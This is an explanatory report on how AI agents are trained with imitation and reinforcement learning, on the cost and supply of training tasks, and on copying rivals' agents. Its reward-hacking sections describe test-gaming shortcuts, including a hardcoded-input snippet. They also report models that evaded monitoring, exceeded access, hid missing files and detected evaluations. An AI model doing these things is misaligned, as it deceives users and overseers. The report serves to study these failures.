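| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.2% | 27.3% |
| UI-Venus-2-27B | 80.5% | 2.8% |

UI-Venus-2-27B, a small specialised model, scores within six points of Claude Fable 5 on the older test but completes almost no tasks on the newer one. The scores come from different testers with different limits, but the contrast is too large for that to explain all of it. With a modest model and the right data, a developer can apparently come close to the leaders on short desktop tasks while still trailing them on long ones.

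Claude Fable 5.1, the best model in the NorthCUA team's tables, earned 77.9% of the available credit on the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0 but fully completed only 41.7% of them. A person would still have had to find and fix what was missing in the rest.

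## How a model learns from its own attempts, and what this costs

Developers use the same two procedures, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to train models on bug fixes, tool calls and recorded clicks. Reinforcement learning needs much more computing power, as well as thousands of running environments and graders that stay reliable under heavy use, so how much of it a developer can do depends largely on its budget.

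### Imitating good trajectories

Supervised fine-tuning works much like pre-training. The model reads a trajectory, and training raises the probability it gives to each token that the agent wrote. The quantity to minimise is

loss = −Σ log π(yᵢ | everything before yᵢ)

where the yᵢ are the tokens of the agent's reasoning and actions. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so training changes the model most where it would have done something else. The sum leaves out test results, web pages and other text that came from the software, because the agent will never have to write them.

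One start-up founder told Barber and Denain that developers that trail the frontier tend to prefer this method. The founder said large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up, while "it's easy to throw stuff into your [supervised fine-tuning] mix". Imitation can also produce large gains. It accounted for about 24 of the 26 points that NorthCUA-Pro gained on everyday desktop tasks.

A model that imitates trajectories also learns their wasteful steps. For *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected successful bug fixes from Claude and MiniMax models. They note that such trajectories can include repeated file reads and repeated test runs with no edit in between. Their system builds a shorter trajectory step by step. At each step, a teacher model proposes several kinds of action, such as locating the fault, editing the code or running the tests. A checker that has the hidden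 tests and the location of the real fix tries each proposal, scores its progress, subtracts points for wasted tokens and keeps the best. A second pass deletes any action that the final fix did not depend on.

The finished trajectory reaches the right file sooner than an agent could without those hints, so the student gets little practice in recovering from mistakes. Han and colleagues follow this training with reinforcement learning, where the model has to deal with its own mistakes.

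### Comparing attempts at the same task

A widely used algorithm for this is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and the grader gives each attempt a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each attempt, which measures how much better or worse it was than the rest of its group:

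Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the Django username task and two of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes everything the model wrote in the two successful attempts more likely and everything it wrote in the other six less likely, in proportion to these advantages. With only one success in eight, the advantages would be +2.65 and −0.38, so a rarer success has a stronger effect.

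If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing, although the developer has paid for eight attempts.

A handful of attempts is thin evidence, so developers usually limit how far one batch can move the model. Cui and colleagues use a common form of this limit, in which training maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₋, 1 + ε₊) · A)

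Here ρ is the probability of an output under the updated model divided by its probability when the model made the attempt, and "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε₊ is 0.2, raising the probability of a good output by more than 20% does not improve the training objective any further.

### How difficult a task should be

The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score, so a task is only useful while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

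| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 47% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% | over 99% |

These numbers fit what buyers ask for. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, a developer that can afford only eight attempts per task would waste about 85% of its groups, and would have to train on easier tasks.

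If one attempt out of 64 succeeds, it has an advantage of about +7.9, while each failure has −0.13. The model therefore changes a great deal because of one attempt, and if the grader passed that attempt by mistake, training reinforces it just as strongly.

Tasks that the model never solves are harder to judge, because they may be impossible. A person can check by trying to solve the task without seeing the answer. Unsolved tasks can still be worth keeping, and one interviewee suggested a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since the model becomes able to solve some of the unsolved ones as training goes on.

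At the other end, developers may retire a task once the model solves about 70% of attempts, probably because the model has little left to gain from it and the same computing would be more useful on a harder task. This limit doesn't follow from the formula, because 64 attempts at such a task will almost certainly include some failures to learn from.

### One score for hundreds of actions

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. That is reasonable for a short calculation, but a coding agent may take hundreds of actions before the tests run. If it reads the same file five times and then fixes the bug, training reinforces all five readings. When a bad edit makes an attempt fail, training also discourages the search that found the right file.

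Cui and colleagues' method, SWE-MILE, adds small rewards for progress along the way. It tracks a quantity Φ that combines how many of the relevant files the agent has found with how many tests have reached their target:

Φ = 0.05 · N + 0.2 · (p − 0.1 · [any test broken] − 0.5 · b)

N is the average exposure of the relevant files, p is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and b is the share of pass-to-pass tests that the agent has broken. A file's exposure is 0.2 once its name appears in search results and 1 once the agent has opened it. The bracket is 1 if the agent has broken any pass-to-pass tests and 0 otherwise. Each action's reward is the change in Φ that it causes. An attempt at the Django task, which has one relevant file, two fail-to-pass tests and 40 pass-to-pass tests, might go like this.

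| Action | Result | Φ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for "username" | The file's name appears | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| Open the file | The agent has the code | 0.05 | +0.04 |
| Correct one validator | One of two tests passes | 0.15 | +0.10 |
| Make a careless edit | Four other tests break | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Undo it and correct the second validator | Everything passes | 0.25 | +0.13 |

The rewards always add up to the final value of Φ, so an agent cannot gain extra reward by opening a file twice or by breaking something and repairing it. SWE-MILE also passes a fraction of each reward back to earlier actions, because a good edit usually depends on the search before it. It then adds the result to the attempt's ordinary advantage.

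Cui and colleagues trained the same model in several ways and measured both its success rate and the average number of steps it took.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Steps | SWE-bench Pro | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 80 | 30.8% | 86 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 114 | 33.9% | 112 |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5% | 117 | 36.6% | 121 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 82 | 39.3% | 78 |

When trained with a single final score, the model solved more problems but took about 40% more steps on the first benchmark. With milestone rewards, it improved further and took barely more steps than before training. SWE-TRACE also scores individual steps, but uses a language model that follows a rubric. Cui and colleagues ran that method themselves, so the comparison may understate its performance.

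Milestone rewards also let a model learn from tasks it cannot yet solve. When every attempt at a task fails, the ordinary advantage is zero, but the milestone rewards still distinguish better attempts from worse ones. They can also reward bad edits. For example, an edit that makes Django reject every username passes both fail-to-pass tests but breaks 15 others, and the formula gives it about +0.14. The ordinary advantage lowers that edit's score if another attempt in the group succeeds, but if none does, training rewards the edit.

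The method also requires the real fix, which identifies the relevant files, and tests that can run at any moment, both of which come with mined bug reports. Tasks such as preparing a presentation lack them, so a developer that wants intermediate rewards there probably has to use a model as the judge.

### Slow attempts

Long attempts also leave expensive hardware idle. In each attempt, the developer's system prepares the environment, the agent works, and the grader runs. Only the agent's work needs graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run the model. If preparation and grading each take one minute and the agent works for five, a system that completes each stage before starting the next uses its GPUs only 71% of the time.

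Cao and colleagues reduced this waste with an asynchronous pipeline. While some agents are working, ordinary processors prepare the environments for the next attempts and grade the finished ones. The pipeline kept the GPUs about 90% busy and ran 1.55 times as fast as a simpler system that limited how many attempts ran at once. They used it to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,500 coding tasks with reinforcement learning alone, which raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 24.4% to 39.4%. They report that this cost less than half as much as training earlier models with similar results, and credit part of the saving to a better code-search tool.

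Cui and colleagues use the same idea to compute milestone rewards with little delay. They repeat the agent's edits in a second copy of the project and run the tests there while the agent keeps working. In an average attempt, the model spent about 327 seconds writing, and the extra testing delayed its end by only 2 seconds.

Some developers go further and update the model before the slowest attempts have finished. The late attempts then come from a slightly older version of the model, and the ratio ρ partly corrects for the difference.

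### What a task costs

Tasks have become a large expense in their own right. Barber and Denain's interviewees, speaking around the start of 2026, mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. They said a very complex software task could cost $20,000, but that this was rare. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. The automatically mined tasks in OpenSWE were much less expensive, at about $32 each.

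Developers pay extra for environments for office work. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A developer pays for each copy once and can reuse it for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack.

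The most quoted estimate of the computing cost is $2,400 per task, from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). The paper assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task in each training run, and that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. That comes to $480 per run, and the paper assumes that the developer uses each task in five runs.

At these prices, a developer that buys 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each, 90 simple website copies and 10 elaborate ones would pay the following amounts.

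| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 × $1,000 | $10.0 million |
| Simple copies | 90 × $20,000 | $1.8 million |
| Elaborate copies | 10 × $300,000 | $3.0 million |
| Computing | 10,000 × $2,400 | $24.0 million |
| Total | | $38.8 million |

At $200 per task the total would be $30.8 million, and at $2,000 it would be $48.8 million. A tenfold increase in the task price therefore raises the total by less than 60%. Erdil and colleagues concluded that cheap tasks are a false economy, and predicted in August 2025 that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each one. They work at Mechanize, which sells training tasks, so they had an interest in that conclusion.

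Whether they are right depends mainly on the cost of computing. Suppose 50% of the $200 tasks and 95% of the $2,000 tasks are good enough to train on. If every task, usable or not, also requires $2,400 of computing, each usable one costs $5,200 from the cheap supplier and about $4,630 from the expensive one. But the GRPO-trained model in Cui and colleagues' experiment wrote only about 29,000 tokens per attempt on SWE-bench Verified, which would reduce computing to about $140 per task. Each usable task would then cost $680 from the cheap supplier and roughly $2,250 from the expensive one. The case for expensive tasks is therefore much stronger for agents that work for hours than for ordinary bug fixes.

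A developer can also find many bad tasks before committing to them. Even on the longer estimate, eight trial attempts cost $60 and would expose most tasks that are trivial or don't run, though they are less likely to expose a grader that accepts wrong answers. The $15 price is also questionable, because it is what customers paid for output from Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues reply that a developer could have sold that capacity instead, but this is true only if customers would have bought it.

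Exclusive rights change the budget more than any of this. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a shared one. At that rate, the cost of the tasks and copies in the example would rise from $14.8 million to between $59 million and $74 million, well above the cost of the computing. The higher price is about what a supplier could earn by selling the same work to four or five developers. A developer that chooses a shared deal pays less, but its rivals can train on the same tasks.

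Tasks also become less useful for training as models improve. Jerry Wu, who runs the supplier Halluminate, estimates that its environments must roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). At that rate, a new environment would have to be about three to four times as complex after a year. Wu has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is consistent with pass rates rising as models improve.

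Estimates of Anthropic's total spending on environments differ widely. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expected this to grow three to five times into 2026. Even if Anthropic was spending $90 million and that grew five times, the total would be less than half of the reported sum. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Wing VC is an investor in the supplier Bespoke Labs. Wing VC would therefore benefit from a high estimate, which makes its lower figure more believable. Anthropic may also have discussed spending more than it went on to spend, which would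 explain some of the gap. Both figures are small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

### Who supplies the tasks

Specialist companies supply many of these environments. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 such companies in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Some have since become substantial businesses. Halluminate, which builds simulated financial work, had nine employees in October, but Wu told Shao that its annualised revenue was in the mid-eight figures and that four of the five leading US developers of closed models were paying customers. That revenue comes to roughly $5 million per employee, although the company also relies on outside experts.

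Investors have continued to fund new suppliers. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July, partly from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, joined an October funding round for a start-up that simulates whole jobs.

The older data companies, which became known for hiring people to write and grade answers, now sell environments too. Scale AI said in early 2026 that environments were part of nearly half of its new data-training projects. Mercor, which recruits experts such as lawyers and doctors, bought the environment maker Deeptune in July. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that Deeptune had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, and that Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June.

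*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. About 91% of it came from model developers, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of the total to its contractors. That revenue also covers other work, such as expert grading, so it is a poor guide to the market for environments, but it does show how much of the industry's spending goes to people.

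The main obstacle is quality control, and money does not remove it. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and that it is hard to make sure they aren't having a language model do the work. One researcher complained that many website copies are too buggy to be useful.

Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new supplier's first customer. They suggest Anthropic wants suppliers to compete enough to push prices down. They think OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall.

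Developers also build tasks themselves, and one founder had noticed "substantially more in-housing". A developer with its own team avoids paying a supplier's margin and does not reveal what it plans to train next. Kourabi and Patel report that several of Meta's rivals largely stopped using Scale AI after Meta took over much of it, because they did not want Meta to know which data they were asking for. OpenAI has been building its own team of human experts, and xAI has hired its own tutors from the start.

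Software companies have another advantage because they own the real product and have records of how people use it. Anthropic has partnered with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnered with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help build environments or tasks, but the terms are not public. Google needs no partner for spreadsheets, documents or email, and Kourabi and Patel report that it has made its products harder to scrape and so harder to copy. Amazon has gone further by blocking most AI agents from its shop and suing Perplexity over a shopping agent.

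The cheapest tasks come from users. A session with a coding agent contains a real request, the files it concerns and often a judgment of the result, because the programmer keeps, edits or discards the change. Kourabi and Patel say such data allowed Cursor and Windsurf to train competitive coding models without a large laboratory's resources. *Feeding the machine*, an article from late 2025, notes that Cursor said its users produce the kind of data that AI developers pay for, and that OpenAI and xAI were reportedly interested in buying it.

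A session is hard to use for reinforcement learning, however, because it records only one attempt. GRPO needs a group of attempts from the same starting point, and customers won't wait for an agent to do the same job 64 times. The developer has to rebuild the user's files and tools as a repeatable environment, as DeepSeek did with its employees' failed requests, or use the session for supervised fine-tuning instead. It also needs a better grader than the user's verdict, since a programmer in a hurry may keep code that is wrong. The files often belong to the user's employer, which may have chosen a contract that forbids training on them.

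## When models learn to satisfy the test instead of the task

A grader measures a stand-in for what the developer wants. In the Django username task, the developer wants a validator that other programmers can rely on, and the grader checks whether 42 tests pass. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the task was meant to require. Any model can learn to do this during reinforcement learning, because a trick that passes the tests gets the same score as a real fix.

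### Why training finds the gap

A shortcut that a model tries once in 100,000 attempts will appear about 160 times in a training run of 16 million attempts. The shortcut may also work on far more tasks than any honest solution. Replacing `$` with `\Z` fixes one kind of bug, but looking up the answer works wherever the model can find it, so training can reinforce that habit across a collection of tasks.

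Like the errors of Kimi K2's judge, cheats do the most damage on hard tasks. If 1% of attempts pass by cheating, cheats make up 2% of the rewarded attempts on a task that the model solves honestly half the time, 50% on a task that it solves honestly 1% of the time, and 100% on an impossible task.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in the company's own training, environments that allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what the developer intends.

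### Three shortcuts in a bug-fixing task

The simplest way for an agent to cheat is to copy the human fix. The repository it receives may still contain later commits, in which case it can find the fix by searching the history. A researcher told Barber and Denain that a model might do this or search for a published solution, and called protection against such cheating "the minimum".

Deleting the later commits hides the fix only if the agent can't get it elsewhere. Other branches in the repository may include it, and the agent may be able to download a newer release of Django. The builder can prevent the download by cutting off internet access, but some projects need a connection to run their tests. Without one, those tests fail even if the agent's code is correct, so the agent can pass only by cheating.

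An agent can also weaken a test. If the grader runs the tests from the agent's own working folder, the agent can delete the check for a line break, or mark the whole test to be skipped. Graders usually prevent this by restoring the original tests before running them. The agent might still have changed a settings file that controls how the tests run, so it is safer to copy only its changes to the program itself into a clean container. This is awkward when the task includes writing tests, because the grader would then discard part of the work.

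The third shortcut is to write code for the test's particular inputs. If the agent can see that a test uses the name "anna" followed by a line break, it can add two lines to the validator:

```
if value == "anna\n":
    raise ValidationError("Invalid username")
```

The validator now rejects that one input but still accepts "bob" followed by a line break. Restoring the tests doesn't help, because the agent never changed them. The builder can hide the tests or have the grader generate new names for every run. Generating new tests is easy for usernames, because a program can check which names are valid, but much harder for software whose correct output nobody can calculate without a working version of the same software.

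Builders often discover such gaps only when a model exploits them, so closing them takes many rounds. They run a model on the task, read the attempts that scored well, repair the grader and run the model again to check whether the repair blocked a legitimate solution or left another exploit open. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking against reward hacking takes "many many iterations". A stronger model may find a gap that the previous one missed, so builders need to reinspect environments that seemed sound last year.

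### What cheating does to the model

A model that learns to cheat in training may behave badly in other situations too. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview and restarted from an earlier saved version. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic attributes this to other training environments whose instructions did. The model had also learned to game a reward for honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats, so a grader for good conduct can fail in the same way as a grader for code.

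By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the system and required staff to get every repaired environment recertified. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, but some were only broken or badly configured, so the share that allowed cheating was smaller. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

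Monitoring can help a lot even if it misses some cheats. If 1% of attempts succeed honestly, 1% succeed by cheating, and monitors remove 90% of the cheats, then the share of cheats among rewarded attempts falls from 50% to about 9%. On an impossible task, the share stays at 100% if any cheats get through, because no attempt can succeed honestly. Developers therefore have to find the impossible tasks as well as the cheats.

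To find out what happens without such efforts, Anthropic deliberately trained a model about the size of its Opus models on 80 of its own flawed environments. Models had cheated in some of these during real training, and reviewers had found that the others allowed cheating. Anthropic then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some based on security incidents from that summer. Another language model made up the results of every tool call, so no real system was at risk.

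In these simulations, the model tended to break out of its restricted environment and attack other systems, including some that belonged to third parties. It would tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building biological weapons when doing so earned a high score from a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity scenarios on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly.

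The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the extra training caused the change. But it doesn't separate the effect of cheating from the effects of anything else the 80 environments had in common. That would require a third model trained on repaired copies of the environments. The share of flawed environments was also far higher than in normal training, where most are sound. The experiment is better evidence of what reward hacking can do than of how much it has affected any released model.

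*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the technical write-up, reports that the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no misbehaviour that would have scored well. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. It had apparently learned to pursue a high score by almost any means, but only where a score was available. That is reassuring about its broader aims, but safety tests without an obvious grader would have missed the problem.

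One remedy is to repair the training environments. Anthropic also found that adding environments designed to teach good conduct can substantially reduce reward hacking. A stranger remedy, inoculation prompting, is to ask for the unwanted behaviour during training, for example by telling the model that any way of passing the tests is acceptable. Because the prompt allows cheating, developers hope the model will link cheating to that permission instead of learning to cheat in general. They leave the permission out when people use the model.

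Anthropic cites two results from 2025 in its own work on inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues showed that the method can prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Azarbal and colleagues showed that using it during reinforcement learning can reduce reward hacking. It is hard to tell in advance which wording will work, and in some cases longer training made the method less effective. It is most useful against gaps that nobody has found, because the developer can permit a trick without knowing what it is.

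### Inflated benchmark scores

Agent benchmarks have the same parts as training tasks, so they have the same loopholes, such as the answers left in the project histories of SWE-bench Pro. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, report that the centre and other evaluators have found agents using their tools to cheat.

When measuring performance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts an attempt as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. This is the right definition for judging a score, because a copied answer isn't evidence of skill even if no rule forbade copying. But it is a poor definition for judging a model's conduct, since a programmer who found the answer in the project's history might reasonably use it.

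Measuring how often agents cheat is normally slow, because someone has to read each successful attempt. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic avoided this by building impossible versions of common benchmarks. A tester could make the Django task impossible by changing a hidden test to require the line break that the issue forbids. Any agent that passes must then have ignored the issue. NIST reports that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more. These rates can't be applied to ordinary tasks, where an agent can also pass by solving the problem.

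The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released as a preview in June 2026, come from more normal tests. *When Your Model Games Its Own Tests* (2026), a post on a blog about Codex, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found cheating in 12.6% of its runs. *GPT-5.6 Sol Cheats the Test* (2026), an earlier post on the same blog, reports that METR, an independent evaluator, detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. Sol cheated so often that METR's estimates of its ability became unstable.

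A simple case shows why. Suppose that in 100 attempts an agent solves 50 tasks honestly, passes 13 by cheating and fails 37.

| How the evaluator treats the 13 cheats | Score |
|---|---|
| As successes | 63% |
| As failures | 50% |
| Leaves them out | 57% |

Counting cheats as successes rewards cheating, while counting them as failures assumes the agent could not have solved those tasks honestly. Leaving them out inflates the agent's score if it cheats mainly on the tasks it finds hardest. The 13-point gap is larger than many of the differences that developers advertise when they release a model. A leak can also reorder a ranking, because models differ in how often they exploit it.

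Test answers become harder to hide as agents improve. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Its answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where an agent may come across them by accident. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Encryption keeps answers out of ordinary search results, but an agent that can write and run programs may be able to undo it.

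### From tests to real work

A user's request usually has no grader attached, so a model that had learned only to pass tests might do no harm in use. The evidence so far is that similar behaviour does appear outside tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, groups the cases into four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server.
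- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Three of the four kinds of case resemble reward hacking, because the agent got around something that blocked it. The fourth, involving the form, is different because the agent did too much. The report includes examples from evaluations as well as internal use, so it shows that Claude does such things but is a poor guide to how often customers would see them.

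Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the incidents it had disclosed over the summer, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during four cybersecurity tests. The tests all came from one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic believes the models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. It suspects that flaws in training environments contributed.

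In a separate test, AISI deliberately enabled internet access and asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. This rate applies to a demanding hacking exercise with the usual cyber safeguards removed, which is far from how most people use an agent.

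*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for more cases in about 481 million transcripts, including records from reinforcement learning and many other evaluations. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. About 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of a connection through which an agent could have reached a real system, so four in 481 million would be a misleading rate. Still, the search makes it unlikely that Anthropic overlooked many incidents of this kind in the records it searched.

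A less dramatic failure may matter more to ordinary customers, which is when a model doesn't mention an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, although they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most of the company's other alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

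Suppose a user asks an agent to compare a month's orders with the refunds, but the refunds file is missing. An honest agent reports that it could not do the comparison. Another agent writes a tidy summary from the orders alone. The user then has no reason to look for the missing file and may act on figures that leave out every refund.

Reward hacking is a plausible reason why agents fail to report obstacles, but this has not been established. If a grader reads only the final document, a confident summary may score higher than an admission that the work is incomplete, and training would then favour agents that leave the obstacle out. Developers can counter this by deliberately removing a file that some tasks need and giving full marks to agents that report it missing.

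OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex substantially reduced the omissions. This fix is quick and easy, but it doesn't change the model, so a company that runs the same model in a different harness may have to write similar instructions.

### Whether the problem is shrinking

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks this flaw could end in disaster. In lectures in Toronto in November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He also said that models already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator seems to be looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

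On this view, repairing known gaps is not enough, because repairs remove only the tricks that people can detect, and training continues to reward the rest. As models take on work that people find hard to judge, more of the tricks will go undetected.

There is also good evidence that developers can reduce reward hacking. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, tended to cheat, which the company noticed only late in training. About a year later, Barber and Denain found that models had become less prone to reward hacking, although their interviewees still considered it a top concern. OpenAI has since reported a much larger improvement. It based a test on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to see whether a model facing hard or impossible tasks would exceed its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, tested with production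 safeguards switched off, exceeded its authorised targets in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

The improvement has not been steady. Sol came out months after Barber and Denain's interviews and set METR's record for detected cheating. More capable models also find more ways to cheat, so a developer has to keep improving its training just to keep the rate of cheating from rising.

The zero for Astra is also hard to interpret. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* describes what appears to be the same test. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and placed a second copy of the prize in the software around the test, where the model was not supposed to go. A model that detects such a trap can avoid it without being more trustworthy elsewhere. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested Astra before release, found that the model often detected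 that it was being evaluated. The newsletter Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour therefore "do not provide substantial evidence" in either direction.

That objection applies less to Anthropic's experiment with the 80 environments, where the model trained to cheat misbehaved more openly in simulations than the public models did. The public models might have recognised the simulations too, but the experiment shows at least that the choice of training environments, which developers control, has a large effect on how models behave.

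Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's summary in the introduction to an interview with him (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens once a model's work is too hard for its graders to check.

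## Copying agent abilities from a rival's model

A developer can have a stronger model do some of the work of writing tasks, grading attempts and producing good trajectories. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) explained that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger ones. Helen Toner runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

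The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict training competing models on their own models' output, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The two companies and the US government say that Chinese developers copy US models on a huge scale anyway, and that agent abilities are among the main targets.

### What a copier collects

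The form of distillation that Google researchers developed in 2015 uses the stronger model's probabilities. For each token, the weaker model (the student) learns to match the probability that the stronger one (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. The quantity to minimise is

loss = −Σᵥ p(v) · log π(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, p is the teacher's probability and π is the student's. Suppose an agent has just edited a file, and the teacher gives a probability of 0.6 to running the tests next and 0.4 to opening another file. If each action were a single token, the student could learn both numbers from one example.

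A paying customer sees only the action the teacher model chose. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original distillation method therefore doesn't work on a rival's commercial model. Copiers instead use ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs, and they need many examples to show the student that two different actions are both reasonable.

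The most useful outputs for copying an agent's abilities are whole trajectories. The finished fix in the Django username task changes two short patterns, and a student model trained only on that fix learns little else. The trajectory also includes the search that found the file, the failing test, the check for a second validator with the same fault, and the final test run. A student trained on these steps can use them on other bugs.

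Trajectories are also hard for the seller to protect. The customer's own harness carries out the agent's actions, so the model has to send each action in readable form, and the customer already has the results of running it. A copier can give coding tasks to a rival's model, test the solutions and keep only the trajectories that succeeded. The seller can withhold only the reasoning between actions, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Anthropic's customers see at most a summary of it.

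That reasoning is valuable because it explains the agent's actions. An agent may open a second file to check for the same pattern, and a student model trained only on the action has to infer the reason. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 (2026) for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic trained a student model on trajectories from Claude Opus 4.8. The student scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified when trained with the full reasoning and 71.8% when trained with summaries.

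Copying is cheap compared with reinforcement learning. At Claude Opus 5.5 prices, a 50-step coding job costs about $12.50 before discounts for repeated input. Collecting 13,000 successful trajectories, about as many as the OpenSWE team used, would cost roughly $160,000 if every attempt succeeded and $325,000 if half did. The example budget for reinforcement learning on 10,000 tasks was $38.8 million.

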